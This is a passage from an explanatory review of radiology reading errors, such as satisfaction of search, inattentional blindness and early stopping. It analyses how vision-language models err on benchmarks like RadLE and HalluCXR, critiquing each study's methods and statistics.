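The selection bias matters for the first experiment on breast images. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023), Adamo, Roque and colleagues showed simulated mammograms to 34 residents and radiologists and 42 students. Each image contained up to two lesions, each a mass or a calcification (calcium deposit). Participants found 52.2 percent of lesions that were alone in an image, but only 29.6 percent of second lesions after finding the first.

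Adamo and colleagues used matched images, the correction that Becker and colleagues consider inadequate. If the two lesions in an image were equally easy to find and chance decided which was found first, the formula would give an expected rate of about 35 percent, and about 17 of the 22.6 points would be an artifact. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the true effect may be much smaller than the published one.

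The students found 36.7 percent of second lesions of the same type as the first and 18.9 percent of those of the other type, as the perceptual-set theory predicts. The experienced readers found 29 to 30 percent of each. They found lesions of the same type faster, so the first lesion may have guided their search without changing what they missed. It is unclear how far these results apply to real mammograms, because every simulated mass was identical. The experienced readers also found no more lesions overall than the students, which suggests that their training helped little with the task.

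The strongest evidence for early stopping comes from the "Ghosts in the Forest" experiments by Hollingworth and colleagues. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles to imitate lesions in dense breast tissue. A scene could contain an obvious face, a faint one, both or neither, and the versions of a scene were otherwise identical. Participants clicked on each face they found and decided when to end the search, within a time limit that averaged 30 seconds per scene.

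| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face found when an obvious face was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Faint face found after the obvious one | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Rate expected after the obvious one if there were no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Time before giving up on a missed faint face, no other face present | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
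| Time before giving up on a missed faint face, obvious face found | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The effect remained after Becker and colleagues' correction in both groups, and both groups stopped searching sooner once they had found a face. The lay participants' times exclude the seconds spent reporting a face. Because of a programming error, the radiologists' times include those seconds, so their search was shortened by even more than the table shows. Lay participants who searched longer after finding an obvious face in other scenes also tended to show a smaller effect (r = −0.32). This correlation is modest and does not prove that stopping early caused the misses, but the original theory predicts it.

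Stopping early may have been sensible in this task. Of the 60 scenes each lay participant saw, 48 contained at least one face. An obvious face appeared in 36 scenes, and only 12 of those also contained a faint one, so after a participant found an obvious face, there was a one-in-three chance that another face remained. Hospital patients can be different, because someone who has broken one bone in a fall is more likely than other people to have broken another. Hollingworth and colleagues say that studies with radiologists and medical images are still needed, and they do not rule out the other explanations.

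Early stopping is therefore a plausible cause when targets are well hidden and time is short. It does not explain the results of the chest-film experiments, in which readers looked at the missed lesions for as long when a nodule was present as when it was absent.

### The gorilla and inattentional blindness

Readers can also miss something obvious without having found anything else. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew and colleagues, 2013) reports that 83 percent of the radiologists tested overlooked a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lung nodule.

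This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to another task. Searching for small white spots narrows attention to them, so a large dark gorilla can go unnoticed. In satisfaction of search, by contrast, finding one abnormality makes a reader less likely to find others. Drew and colleagues did not vary whether the radiologists had already found a nodule, so their experiment did not test whether finding one made them more likely to miss the gorilla.

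Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla, because it is not a medical finding. They train to look for incidental findings, which are abnormalities outside the main purpose of the examination, and Wu and Wolfe note that doctors usually expect radiologists to report these. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five radiology papers on the subject, also covers experiments in which the unexpected object was clinically important, such as a large breast mass.

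The two effects can produce identical reports. Suppose a radiologist searching for lung nodules reports one and misses a breast mass. If she would have missed the mass even without the nodule on the scan, but seen it when asked to report everything, the narrow task caused the miss. If she would have seen the mass without the nodule on the scan, while still searching for nodules, the nodule caused the miss. Telling the two effects apart takes one experiment that changes the task and another that changes the image.

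### When a miss counts as satisfaction of search

A report that mentions one abnormality and omits another, like those behind the 22 percent in Kim and Mansfield's file, is not enough. The experiments suggest stricter conditions, which apply equally to a vision-language model:

1. The reader detects the missed abnormality more often when the other one is absent. The two versions of the image are otherwise identical, and so are the instruction and the time allowed.
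2. The reader found the other abnormality before missing this one. Otherwise its mere presence may have been enough.
3. The analysis includes all the cases regardless of the order of discovery, or compares the selected cases with the rate expected if there were no effect.
4. The experimenters also count false alarms, to find out whether the reader detects less or has only become more reluctant to report.

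An effect that meets these conditions is a subsequent search miss. To call it satisfaction of search in the original sense, researchers must also show that the reader stopped searching early because of the first finding.

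## Expert analysis of models' answers and reasoning

Many recent vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace resembles what Berbaum's readers said aloud about what they were looking at and what they suspected. Models have no eye movements to record, but radiologists can compare the trace with the image and try to identify the step that went wrong.

### Radiology's Last Exam

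Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, adapted Kim and Mansfield's categories to such traces. Their test, RadLE v1, consists of 50 hard cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 radiographs) contributed by radiologists and residents from several institutions. Two radiologists selected only cases in which the image alone supports a single, unambiguous diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact answer scored 1 point and a partly correct answer scored 0.5. The team used each model through its public website in August 2025, with reasoning mode on, and ran the test three times.

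| Reader | Published accuracy | Accuracy recalculated from the results for CT, MRI and radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 87% |
| Trainees | 45% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 1% |

The two columns agree for the models but not for the humans. Trainees scored 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on radiographs, so their overall accuracy cannot have been 45 percent. Weighting these scores by number of cases gives 56 percent.

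This discrepancy affects a claim the team made in November. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its API. They concluded that a general-purpose model had overtaken trainees for the first time. If the trainees really scored 56 percent, the web result is below their score and the API result only matches it. The five earlier models did worse than the trainees whichever trainee score is correct.

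GPT-5 scored 25 percent at low and medium reasoning effort and only 26 percent at high effort, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds at low effort to 66 at high. A later version of the test, RadLE 2.0, also measures whether models leave cases to a human when they should, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

### The taxonomy and its examples

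Radiologists and cognitive psychologists reviewed the reasoning traces to find out how the models went wrong. They settled on six types of error in three groups, and Datta and colleagues illustrate these errors with traces from GPT-5.

| Group | Type | Correct diagnosis | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Under-detection | Ureterocele, a bulge of the ureter into the bladder | Did not mention the bulge |
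| Perceptual | Over-detection | The same case | Reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Perceptual | Mislocalization | Hydatid cyst, caused by a parasite, in the heart's right atrium | Described a cyst in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, but did not place it in the atrium |
| Interpretive | Misinterpretation | Dislocated joint between collarbone and shoulder blade | Noted the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
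| Interpretive | Premature closure | Joubert's syndrome, a malformation of the brain | Diagnosed a different disease from a change in one part of the brainstem and wrote "no further explanations needed" |
| Communication | Findings-summary discordance | Abnormal chest film | Described a slender heart and overinflated lungs, then called the film normal |

The taxonomy omits four of Kim and Mansfield's types: errors of technique, complications of procedures, errors due to a missing or wrong history, and failures of communication between doctors. Datta and colleagues explain that these cannot arise when a model is given a single image, with no history, earlier scans or colleagues to consult. The same restriction rules out errors that involve an earlier examination or report. Datta and colleagues also omit satisfaction of search, but give no reason. A single image can show two abnormalities,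 but a test that accepts only one diagnosis is a poor way to find out whether a model missed the second.

Mislocalization and over-detection cover misplaced and fabricated findings, which the older list left out, but neither example is entirely clear. The heart lies in the mediastinum, so GPT-5's location for the hydatid cyst was imprecise, not wrong. Over-detection covers any reported finding that the image does not support, so it includes both over-calling and fabrication. The kidney cysts look like a fabrication, but GPT-5 also described a "spider-like pattern", so it may have over-called the branching channels of contrast dye that this type of X-ray, a urogram, normally shows. "Communication error" now means that a model's conclusion contradicts its findings. It used to mean that a message failed to reach the treating doctor.

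Datta and colleagues add four cognitive biases as "modifiers" that may influence these errors:

- **Confirmation or anchoring bias.** In a child with part of the thighbone missing, GPT-5 briefly noted features of the correct diagnosis but returned to its first idea, a malformed hip joint.
- **Availability bias.** It tended to read rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels as common acute conditions such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues suspect that these are more frequent in public training data.
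- **Inattentional bias.** In a patient with high pressure in the veins of the liver, it concentrated on an artifact in the spleen and ignored the shrunken liver and the swollen veins of the esophagus.
- **Framing effects.** In a foot with two abnormal connections between bones, it identified both but named only one in its diagnosis.

All four labels are claims about what caused an error. The spleen case looks like satisfaction of search, for example, but nobody showed GPT-5 the same scan without the artifact to test whether the artifact caused the error. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they observed tendencies and did not establish mechanisms.

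### Missing counts and a restrictive prompt

The evidence for the taxonomy is a set of examples. Datta and colleagues write that perceptual errors, particularly under-detection, were prevalent, but they don't report how often any type occurred or how well the raters agreed. The examples all come from one model. GPT-5's scores varied somewhat between runs (the intraclass correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an error in one trace might not appear in the next.

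The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It told each model to state only the single most specific diagnosis, in one line, without description, explanation or any statement of uncertainty. "No further explanations needed" may mean that GPT-5 stopped considering alternatives, or it may only restate that rule. The prompt's effect is clearer in the foot case, where GPT-5 had found both connections. Datta and colleagues think it dropped one because the prompt asked for a single, specific diagnosis. A prompt that asked for all findings might well have avoided this omission.

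A trace for another case, a hernia through the abdominal wall, is harder to interpret. GPT-5 wrote that the patient "already had ileocolic intussusception", in which one section of bowel slides into another, and referred to a previous diagnosis of Crohn's disease, although nobody had given it a history. It may have made one up, an error that none of the six types covers. Text from one case may instead have leaked into another, even though the team deleted each conversation before the next case. The team's November update describes an appendicitis case in which GPT-5 had considered these same two diagnoses. The trace may also have garbled GPT-5's own earlier guesses, since OpenAI and Google at the time showed users of their chat services a summary of the model's reasoning, not the full text.

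### Whether a trace shows how the answer arose

The reviewer uses the model's reasoning trace to distinguish under-detection from misinterpretation. If the raised collarbone appears in GPT-5's trace, the reviewer concludes that the model detected the sign but misinterpreted it. This conclusion is reasonable only if the model's descriptions come from the image.

A model's description of an image may not come from the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, often describe and reason about images that nobody has supplied. They saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest films, and its explanations were comparable to those of models that could process the films. In *CheXthought* (2026), researchers asked several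 models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but attached no film, and every model reported disease every time. A correct description of a collarbone is better evidence that a model used the film, because the model is unlikely to have guessed it, but a stock phrase such as "overinflated lungs" could easily come from the language model alone.

Agreement between a model's explanation and its answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, and to explain each choice in a sentence. On one of their two sets of mammograms, the category and the explanation were both wrong in 56 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model. The category was wrong but the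 explanation correct in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

One of their mammograms belonged in category 0, which means the patient needs further imaging. InternVL3 chose category 0, but its explanation described a normal breast, which is category 1. MedGemma also described a normal breast and chose category 1. An accuracy score would count InternVL3's answer as correct, although it contradicts the explanation, and would count MedGemma's consistent answer as wrong. In RadLE's terms, InternVL3 made a communication error. Datta and colleagues present their taxonomy as an account of diagnostic failures, so it could easily leave out errors that accompany a correct answer.

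A description can influence the answer even if it does not come from the image. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this by changing one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and having the model continue from the altered text. They used mostly yes-or-no questions about radiology images and kept those for which the change implied a different answer. LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match the edit in 73.5 percent of these cases and MedGemma's in 61.6 percent. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered only 3.3 and 0.5 percent of their answers, respectively.

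Changes to whether a finding was present carried over to the answer in 86 percent of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74 percent for MedGemma, but changes of side did so in only 17 and 47 percent. The results for side come from only 29 and 38 questions. If they hold more widely, reviewers should be cautious about blaming a wrong diagnosis on a wrong side in the trace, because the answer may not depend on it.

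Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence that explanations are informative. They had 18 models answer questions about, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict the answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

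gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain would be 9 of the 30 points still missing, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. The questions consisted only of text, so these results show that explanations carry some information about how a model decides, but they don't show that its descriptions of images are genuine.

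A trace is therefore more useful for identifying a model's errors than their causes. A radiologist can check whether a sentence about kidney cysts is false by looking at the image, whatever led the model to write it. "Premature closure" and "anchoring" are hypotheses about how the model reached its answer, and testing them requires changing the prompt, the image or the reasoning.

### Errors counted by expert graders

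*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of each type of error, which RadLE does not. The team gave five models 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, each with one to four images and a history averaging nine words. Unlike the RadLE team, they asked for a description of the images as well as the most probable diagnosis and two alternatives. Five neuroradiologists averaged 86 percent accuracy on the same cases. Two neuroradiologists then sorted the models' errors into five types, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

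| | Gemini 2.0 | OpenAI o1 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 35% | 27% | 24% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong region or side | 26% | 29% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Inaccurate description of findings | 35% | 43% | 54% | 58% | 72% |
| Wrong type of image | 6% | 11% | 21% | 18% | 27% |
| Hallucinated finding | 17% | 19% | 26% | 23% | 42% |
| Overlooked abnormality | 27% | 25% | 31% | 33% | 41% |
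| *Overlooked abnormalities as a share of all errors* | *24%* | *20%* | *17%* | *19%* | *17%* |

(In their text, Meddeb and colleagues attribute the 42 percent for hallucinated findings to Qwen. Their table gives it to Grok, which has the highest rate of every type of error.)

In the last row, calculated from the others, omissions make up a much smaller share of errors than in Kim and Mansfield's file, where under-reading alone accounted for 42 percent. The two shares are only loosely comparable. A file of delayed diagnoses overrepresents omissions, while Meddeb and colleagues made them less likely by selecting images that clearly showed the disease, so that the models did not have to search a whole scan. Still, every model's most common error was an inaccurate description, and errors of region or side were about as common as omissions or more common, so the counts do not support the idea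 that models mainly fail to detect findings.

The models confused left and right and often placed abnormalities in the temporal lobe when they were in other lobes. They also mistook one type of MRI scan for another, an error that Kim and Mansfield's list does not include. Most took susceptibility-weighted images, which reveal small bleeds, for ordinary T1 or T2 scans, and consistently misread diseases that show up mainly on susceptibility-weighted images. In another case, OpenAI o1 suggested scarring of the hippocampus, although the hippocampus looked normal and the patient had a tumor elsewhere. The image was a coronal slice, the view radiologists usually choose to examine the hippocampus. The model may have inferred the disease from the view, which would make its answer ungrounded, but one case is not enough to tell.

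Newer models recognize the type of image almost perfectly but are less reliable at identifying the abnormality. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on 198 multiple-choice questions with images. Two radiologists graded the reasoning behind each answer. The models named the type of scan and the part of the body correctly in 99 to 100 percent of cases, but identified the abnormality in 68 percent (Yuanbao, a Chinese assistant) to 88 percent (Gemini 3 Pro). When the radiologists graded 200 responses independently, they agreed on at least 97.5 percent.

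Even with agreement this high, the grades may not measure vision. All five models were better at locating the abnormality than at identifying it. Yuanbao gave the correct location for 168 images but identified the abnormality in only 135, so it correctly located at least 33 abnormalities that it had not identified. The wording of the questions may have revealed the location. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions contained useful text and that they did not test the models without the images.

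Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many errors were perceptual and how many were interpretive. Gemini 3 Pro answered 170 questions correctly and identified the abnormality in 175. If it identified the abnormality every time it answered correctly, it also identified it in five of its 28 wrong answers and missed it in the other 23, or 82 percent. The same calculation gives 78 to 88 percent for the other models, close to the 60 to 80 percent of their own errors that radiologists usually describe as perceptual. But the resemblance may come from the counting method, because both estimates treat every omission as a perceptual error.

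## Benchmarks that count model errors by type

Radiologists can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but counting errors in thousands requires software that compares each answer with a written record of what the film shows. Wang and Li used such software in HalluCXR, which they released in May 2026. They took 856 frontal chest films of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one US hospital, and asked six models three questions about each film. They counted 44,888 errors of eight types in the resulting 15,408 answers.

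### Scoring one answer

The reference standard is a set of 12 labels, such as "pleural effusion" and "fracture", that a program extracted from the radiologist's original report. The first check on an answer is a keyword search that skips negated phrases such as "no evidence of" and compares the remaining findings with the labels. It detects only fabrications and omissions. For the second check, Wang and Li used Google's Gemini as a judge. They gave it the labels, the report and the answer, but not the film. Gemini assigned each error a type and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (dangerous).

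Suppose a report describes a small effusion on the right, some collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and possible edema. A model writes: "Moderate left pleural effusion. Pulmonary edema. Enlarged heart. No pneumothorax."

| Part of the answer | Keyword search | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, but "moderate" and "left" | No error | Severity distortion and spatial error |
| Edema | No error, because the label is uncertain | No error |
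| Enlarged heart | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| No pneumothorax | No error | No error |
| No mention of atelectasis | Omission | Omission |
| **Errors** | **2** | **4** |

The judge's count drops to three if the definition of hallucination excludes omissions. Only the keyword search checked GPT-5.1's answers, because GPT-5.1 served as a second judge for the other models. This answer would therefore count as two errors for GPT-5.1 and four for any other model, so GPT-5.1's total of 5,342 errors is not comparable with the other models' totals.

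### Types of error

| Type | Errors | Share of all errors | Share without omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 22,560 | 50.3% | 72.0% |
| Omission | 13,542 | 30.2% | – |
| Reasoning error | 2,921 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Severity distortion | 1,888 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Invented detail | 1,311 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Wrong side or location | 1,299 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Generic template text | 1,218 | 2.7% | 3.9% |
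| Self-contradiction | 149 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **44,888** | | **31,346 errors** |

"Fabrication" here means any reported finding that is not in the reference standard, so it includes over-calls. Nobody knows how many of the 22,560 were fabricated in the strict sense.

The ratio of fabrications to omissions varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash made 5.8 fabrications for every omission and GPT-5.1 made 3.1, while LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, made about equal numbers of each. BiomedCLIP made more omissions than fabrications, but it is not a vision-language model in the usual sense because it writes no text and only matches a film to ready-made labels.

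The models most often fabricated common findings such as lung opacity (29.6 percent), pleural effusion (28.2 percent) and an enlarged heart (24.1 percent). They most often omitted a widened mediastinum (79.8 percent), fractures (75.0 percent) and pneumothorax (71.2 percent), which are rarer. Only 18 of the films had a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax, and Wang and Li warn that labeling mistakes may inflate the omission rates for such rare findings.

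They also report that 51.9 percent of errors on normal films were of severity 3, compared with 27.4 to 43.8 percent on films with disease. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A normal film has no findings to omit, so the errors on it are mostly false positives, and a fabricated pneumothorax on a normal film is the scale's example of a dangerous error. However, only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest share of answers with at least one severe error on normal films (66.7 percent). The other five models had their highest share on some group of abnormal films.

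Radiologists may also consider false findings less dangerous than a benchmark's designers do. To test a method of scoring reports, *RadMatch* (2026) inserted errors meant to be clinically significant into chest and abdominal reports. Four radiologists who did not know which errors had been planted judged 71 percent of the hallucinated findings insignificant, since an added finding is often benign.

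### Question type, confidence, length and voting

When Wang and Li asked for a description of all findings, the five text-writing models made at least one error in 82 to 97 percent of their answers. The range was 97 to 99 percent for differential diagnoses, which list conditions that might explain the image, and 21 to 65 percent for yes-or-no questions about one finding. Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as an easy first defense, but much of the improvement is probably because such an answer can be wrong about only one finding, while a description can be wrong about any of 12.

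The lowest error rates on these questions are also misleading. The right answer was "yes" 79 percent of the time, so a program that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had error rates of 20.8 and 20.9 percent, and both usually answered "yes". Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 52.7 and 50.0 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, so many of their correct answers must have been ungrounded. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8 percent, but the best balanced accuracy of the six models, 74.2 percent.

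The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Qwen2-VL gave 100 percent confidence for 89 percent of its answers, and 73.6 percent of those answers contained an error. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 11 percentage points, compared with 41 for GPT-5.1. However, each answer had a single confidence figure, so a model that described ten findings could not give a lower figure for just one of them.

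Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length separated the two fairly well overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most short answers were replies to yes-or-no questions, though, and these had fewer errors anyway. Within question types, the area was 0.79 for differential diagnoses and 0.65 for descriptions, but no better than chance for yes-or-no questions, at 0.45.

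Wang and Li also had the six models vote on each finding:

| Rule for reporting a finding | False positive rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least three models report it | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

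The headline result, an 84.8 percent reduction in fabrication, comes from comparing the last voting rule with the first. The first rule is an easy baseline to beat because it collects the false alarms of all six models. The last rule misses more than half of the findings, so voting mostly replaced fabricated findings with missed ones.

### Reliability of the count

The judge identified 39,546 of the 44,888 recorded errors and rarely found an answer without any. Two of the benchmark's creators, who have training in clinical informatics but are not described as radiologists, checked 210 of the judged answers and found errors in 172. The judge flagged 171 of those, but also 34 of the 38 in which they found none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that had errors with the share of answers with errors that it flagged, was 0.907, compared with 0.901 for flagging every answer.

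Agreement beyond chance between the judge and the humans was very low (kappa 0.15). Wang and Li attribute this to the scarcity of clean answers, which does lower kappa but does not justify 34 false flags out of 38. The second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.52). The keyword search agreed much better with the human annotators (kappa 0.87), but it added only GPT-5.1's errors to the total.

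Some of the omissions were probably not mistakes. The keyword search found a wrong answer to about 1,700 of the yes-or-no questions, yet Wang and Li report 3,511 omissions for them. Since each question concerned a single finding, the judge seems to have penalized models for leaving out findings they weren't asked about.

The request for a differential diagnosis probably inflated the count of fabrications in a similar way. Answers to it contained 8,375 fabrications, apparently 45 percent of the total for the five judged models. A radiologist who sees a hazy patch might reasonably list pneumonia, edema and atelectasis as possibilities. If the report mentions only atelectasis, a model that gives the same list can be counted as making two fabrications. Wang and Li acknowledge that this question may encourage speculation, particularly on normal films.

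The labels also have the weakness that Kozłowski described, so some of the "fabrications" may be real findings that the radiologist's report left out.

Three of the six models were open models from 2024 with only 6 or 7 billion parameters, and Wang and Li ran them in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. Newer models might do better, but the two recent commercial models tested had no clear advantage. The keyword search found errors in 71 percent of answers from GPT-5.1 and the same share from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 67 percent from LLaVA-NeXT.

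None of these problems undermines the finding that the models made many fabrications and omissions, but the exact split between the two is much less certain.

### Other ways to classify the errors

*Med-StepBench* separates two kinds of false lesion report that HalluCXR does not distinguish. It covers PET/CT, which combines a CT scan with a map of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Tumors take up the tracer, but so do some healthy organs. "Lesion fabrication" means reporting a lesion where there is none, and "phantom lesion" means mistaking normal uptake or an artifact for disease. Radiologists would call the second error over-calling. The scheme also has categories for a lesion assigned to the wrong organ, a confusion of left and right within an organ, an invented measurement, and a denial of plainly visible uptake.

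The benchmark groups these errors by four steps in reading a scan: recognizing the anatomy, identifying lesions, describing them and reaching a diagnosis. It pairs 12,500 scans from a Vietnamese hospital with about a million true or false statements, and models must decide whether each statement fits the image. GPT-4o's F1 score for catching false statements was 0.98 on anatomy but 0.69 to 0.73 on the later steps.

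Even those later scores overstate how well the models perform. Two-thirds of the lesion statements in the data set are false, so a program that rejected every statement would have an F1 score of 0.80 on the lesion step if the test used the same mix. No model reached 0.75 on that step. For the last two steps, where half the statements are false, rejecting everything would give 0.67, and the best model scored 0.76.

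Models also accepted more false statements when these came with a plausible explanation written by a clinician. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88 percent of false statements without such an explanation and 70 percent with one. *Med-StepBench* reports scores by step rather than by type of error, and it tests how well models judge statements, not how well they write reports. It therefore cannot show how often a model would fabricate a lesion in its own draft.

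Other researchers classify errors by the harm they could do. *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines 12 types of error, developed with physicians, and rates the clinical risk of each as low, medium or high. It tests three models on 685 chest cases annotated by experts rather than software, and combines the errors into a risk-weighted score. This score can rank a model with a few dangerous omissions below one with many harmless additions, even though the first model made fewer errors.

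The best evidence on how errors have changed over time comes from outside medicine. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film scenes with complex social behavior. Each model described what was happening, and the researchers compared its description with the one that people had voted the best. They distinguished five types of error:

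- **Detection error:** the model does not detect a relevant object.
- **Recognition error:** it detects the object but takes it for something else, such as a lamp for a gun.
- **Scene understanding error:** it recognizes the object but leaves it out of the description.
- **Hallucination:** it mentions an object that is not there and that is not a misreading of something else.
- **Spatial dependence error:** its description depends on different parts of the image from those that people rely on.

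This scheme separates omissions by cause, which a simple count cannot do. With the newer models, Murlidaran and Eckstein asked follow-up questions about anything missing from a description, such as whether a person by the wall was holding something. If the model could then name the object, they classified the omission as a failure of scene understanding. However, a model that tends to say "yes", as two did in HalluCXR, might appear to have detected an object it had missed.

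The four older models, from 2017 to 2022, made all five types of error, especially on the film scenes. The five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no errors except spatial dependence errors. A model can make a spatial dependence error and still describe the scene correctly, because it can rely on different parts of the image than people do. The measure is also crude, because the researchers covered each third of an image in turn and correlated the effects on people's descriptions with the effects on the model's, so each correlation rests on only three data points.

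GPT-5.1 made very few errors on photographs and many on chest films. Chest films may be harder for it, but the tasks were also very different. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked for a single sentence about each photograph and told the models to leave out irrelevant objects, while GPT-5.1's descriptions of chest films averaged about 2,000 characters. Murlidaran and Eckstein caution that 200 images is a small sample and that their results do not mean the models match people on all visual tasks.

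### Comparing models with radiologists

Over-reading made up 1 percent of the errors in Kim and Mansfield's cases, and fabrication made up 50 percent in HalluCXR. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that only models report findings that aren't there. Kim and Mansfield collected delayed diagnoses, which would include few false alarms. Their "over-reading" is also narrower than HalluCXR's "fabrication", which includes every false positive.

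The reference standards differ as well. Reviewers of the delayed diagnoses knew the patient's eventual diagnosis. HalluCXR's labels come from the radiologists' own reports, so those reports would score nearly perfectly on the same test.

The share of each error type also depends on how many opportunities a model has to make it, as in screening. The 856 films have 12 labels each, or 10,272 labels, of which 1,382 are positive, 308 are uncertain and 8,582 are negative or unmentioned. A model therefore has about six chances to fabricate a finding for each chance to omit one. A model that reported 10 percent of the absent findings and missed 50 percent of the present ones would make 858 fabrications and 691 omissions. Fabrications would be 55 percent of its errors, even though it was five times as likely to make an error on a present finding as on an absent one.

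In a fair comparison, radiologists and models would read the same ordinary films, healthy patients included, and graders would apply the same definitions without knowing who wrote which report. The reference standard would have to be independent of both. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, come close. They studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest film and a CT scan on the same day, and compared the radiologists' original reports with those of five medical models. The CT scans showed which of 15 findings each patient had. Adding up their results for the individual findings gives the following totals:

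| Source of reports | Findings missed | False findings | False findings as a share of errors | Reports rated as containing a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 582 | 73 | 11% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 395 | 265 | 40% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 441 | 422 | 49% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 592 | 159 | 21% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 603 | 148 | 20% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 732 | 319 | 30% | 11.0% |

False findings made up a larger share of errors for all five models than for the radiologists, but the gap was far smaller than the one between 1 and 50 percent. Misses were the more common error for every model, as they were for the radiologists. The false findings often overstated something real. For example, a third of AIRead's were reports of an enlarged heart when CT showed a heart size within the normal range.

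The last column counts as hallucinations only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, such as a comparison with an earlier examination. Lim and colleagues found that MAIRA-2 made the most such statements but reported relatively few false findings. MedGemma reported the most false findings but had fewer hallucinations than three of the other models. A ranking by hallucination rate would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital that mainly wanted to avoid false alarms.

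The comparison still has flaws. CT reveals some abnormalities that a chest film cannot show, which inflates the miss counts of both the models and the radiologists. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so they may have left out minor findings they noticed. They also had clinical information that the models lacked, and some may have seen the CT scan before finalizing their reports. A program extracted the findings from the reports. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes AIRead.

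A second comparison, unlike the first, found more omissions in the model's reports than in the original ones. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million of the clinic's chest examinations. Nine radiologists reviewed original and AI-written reports on the same films without knowing which were which, and the analysis covered 561 examinations. They found at least one missing sentence in 8.0 percent of the original reports and 12.7 percent of the model's. Errors within a sentence, which include hallucinations and wrong locations, were almost equally common in the two sets, at 11.0 and 12.3 percent. Critical errors appeared in 3.0 percent of the original reports and 4.6 percent of the model's.

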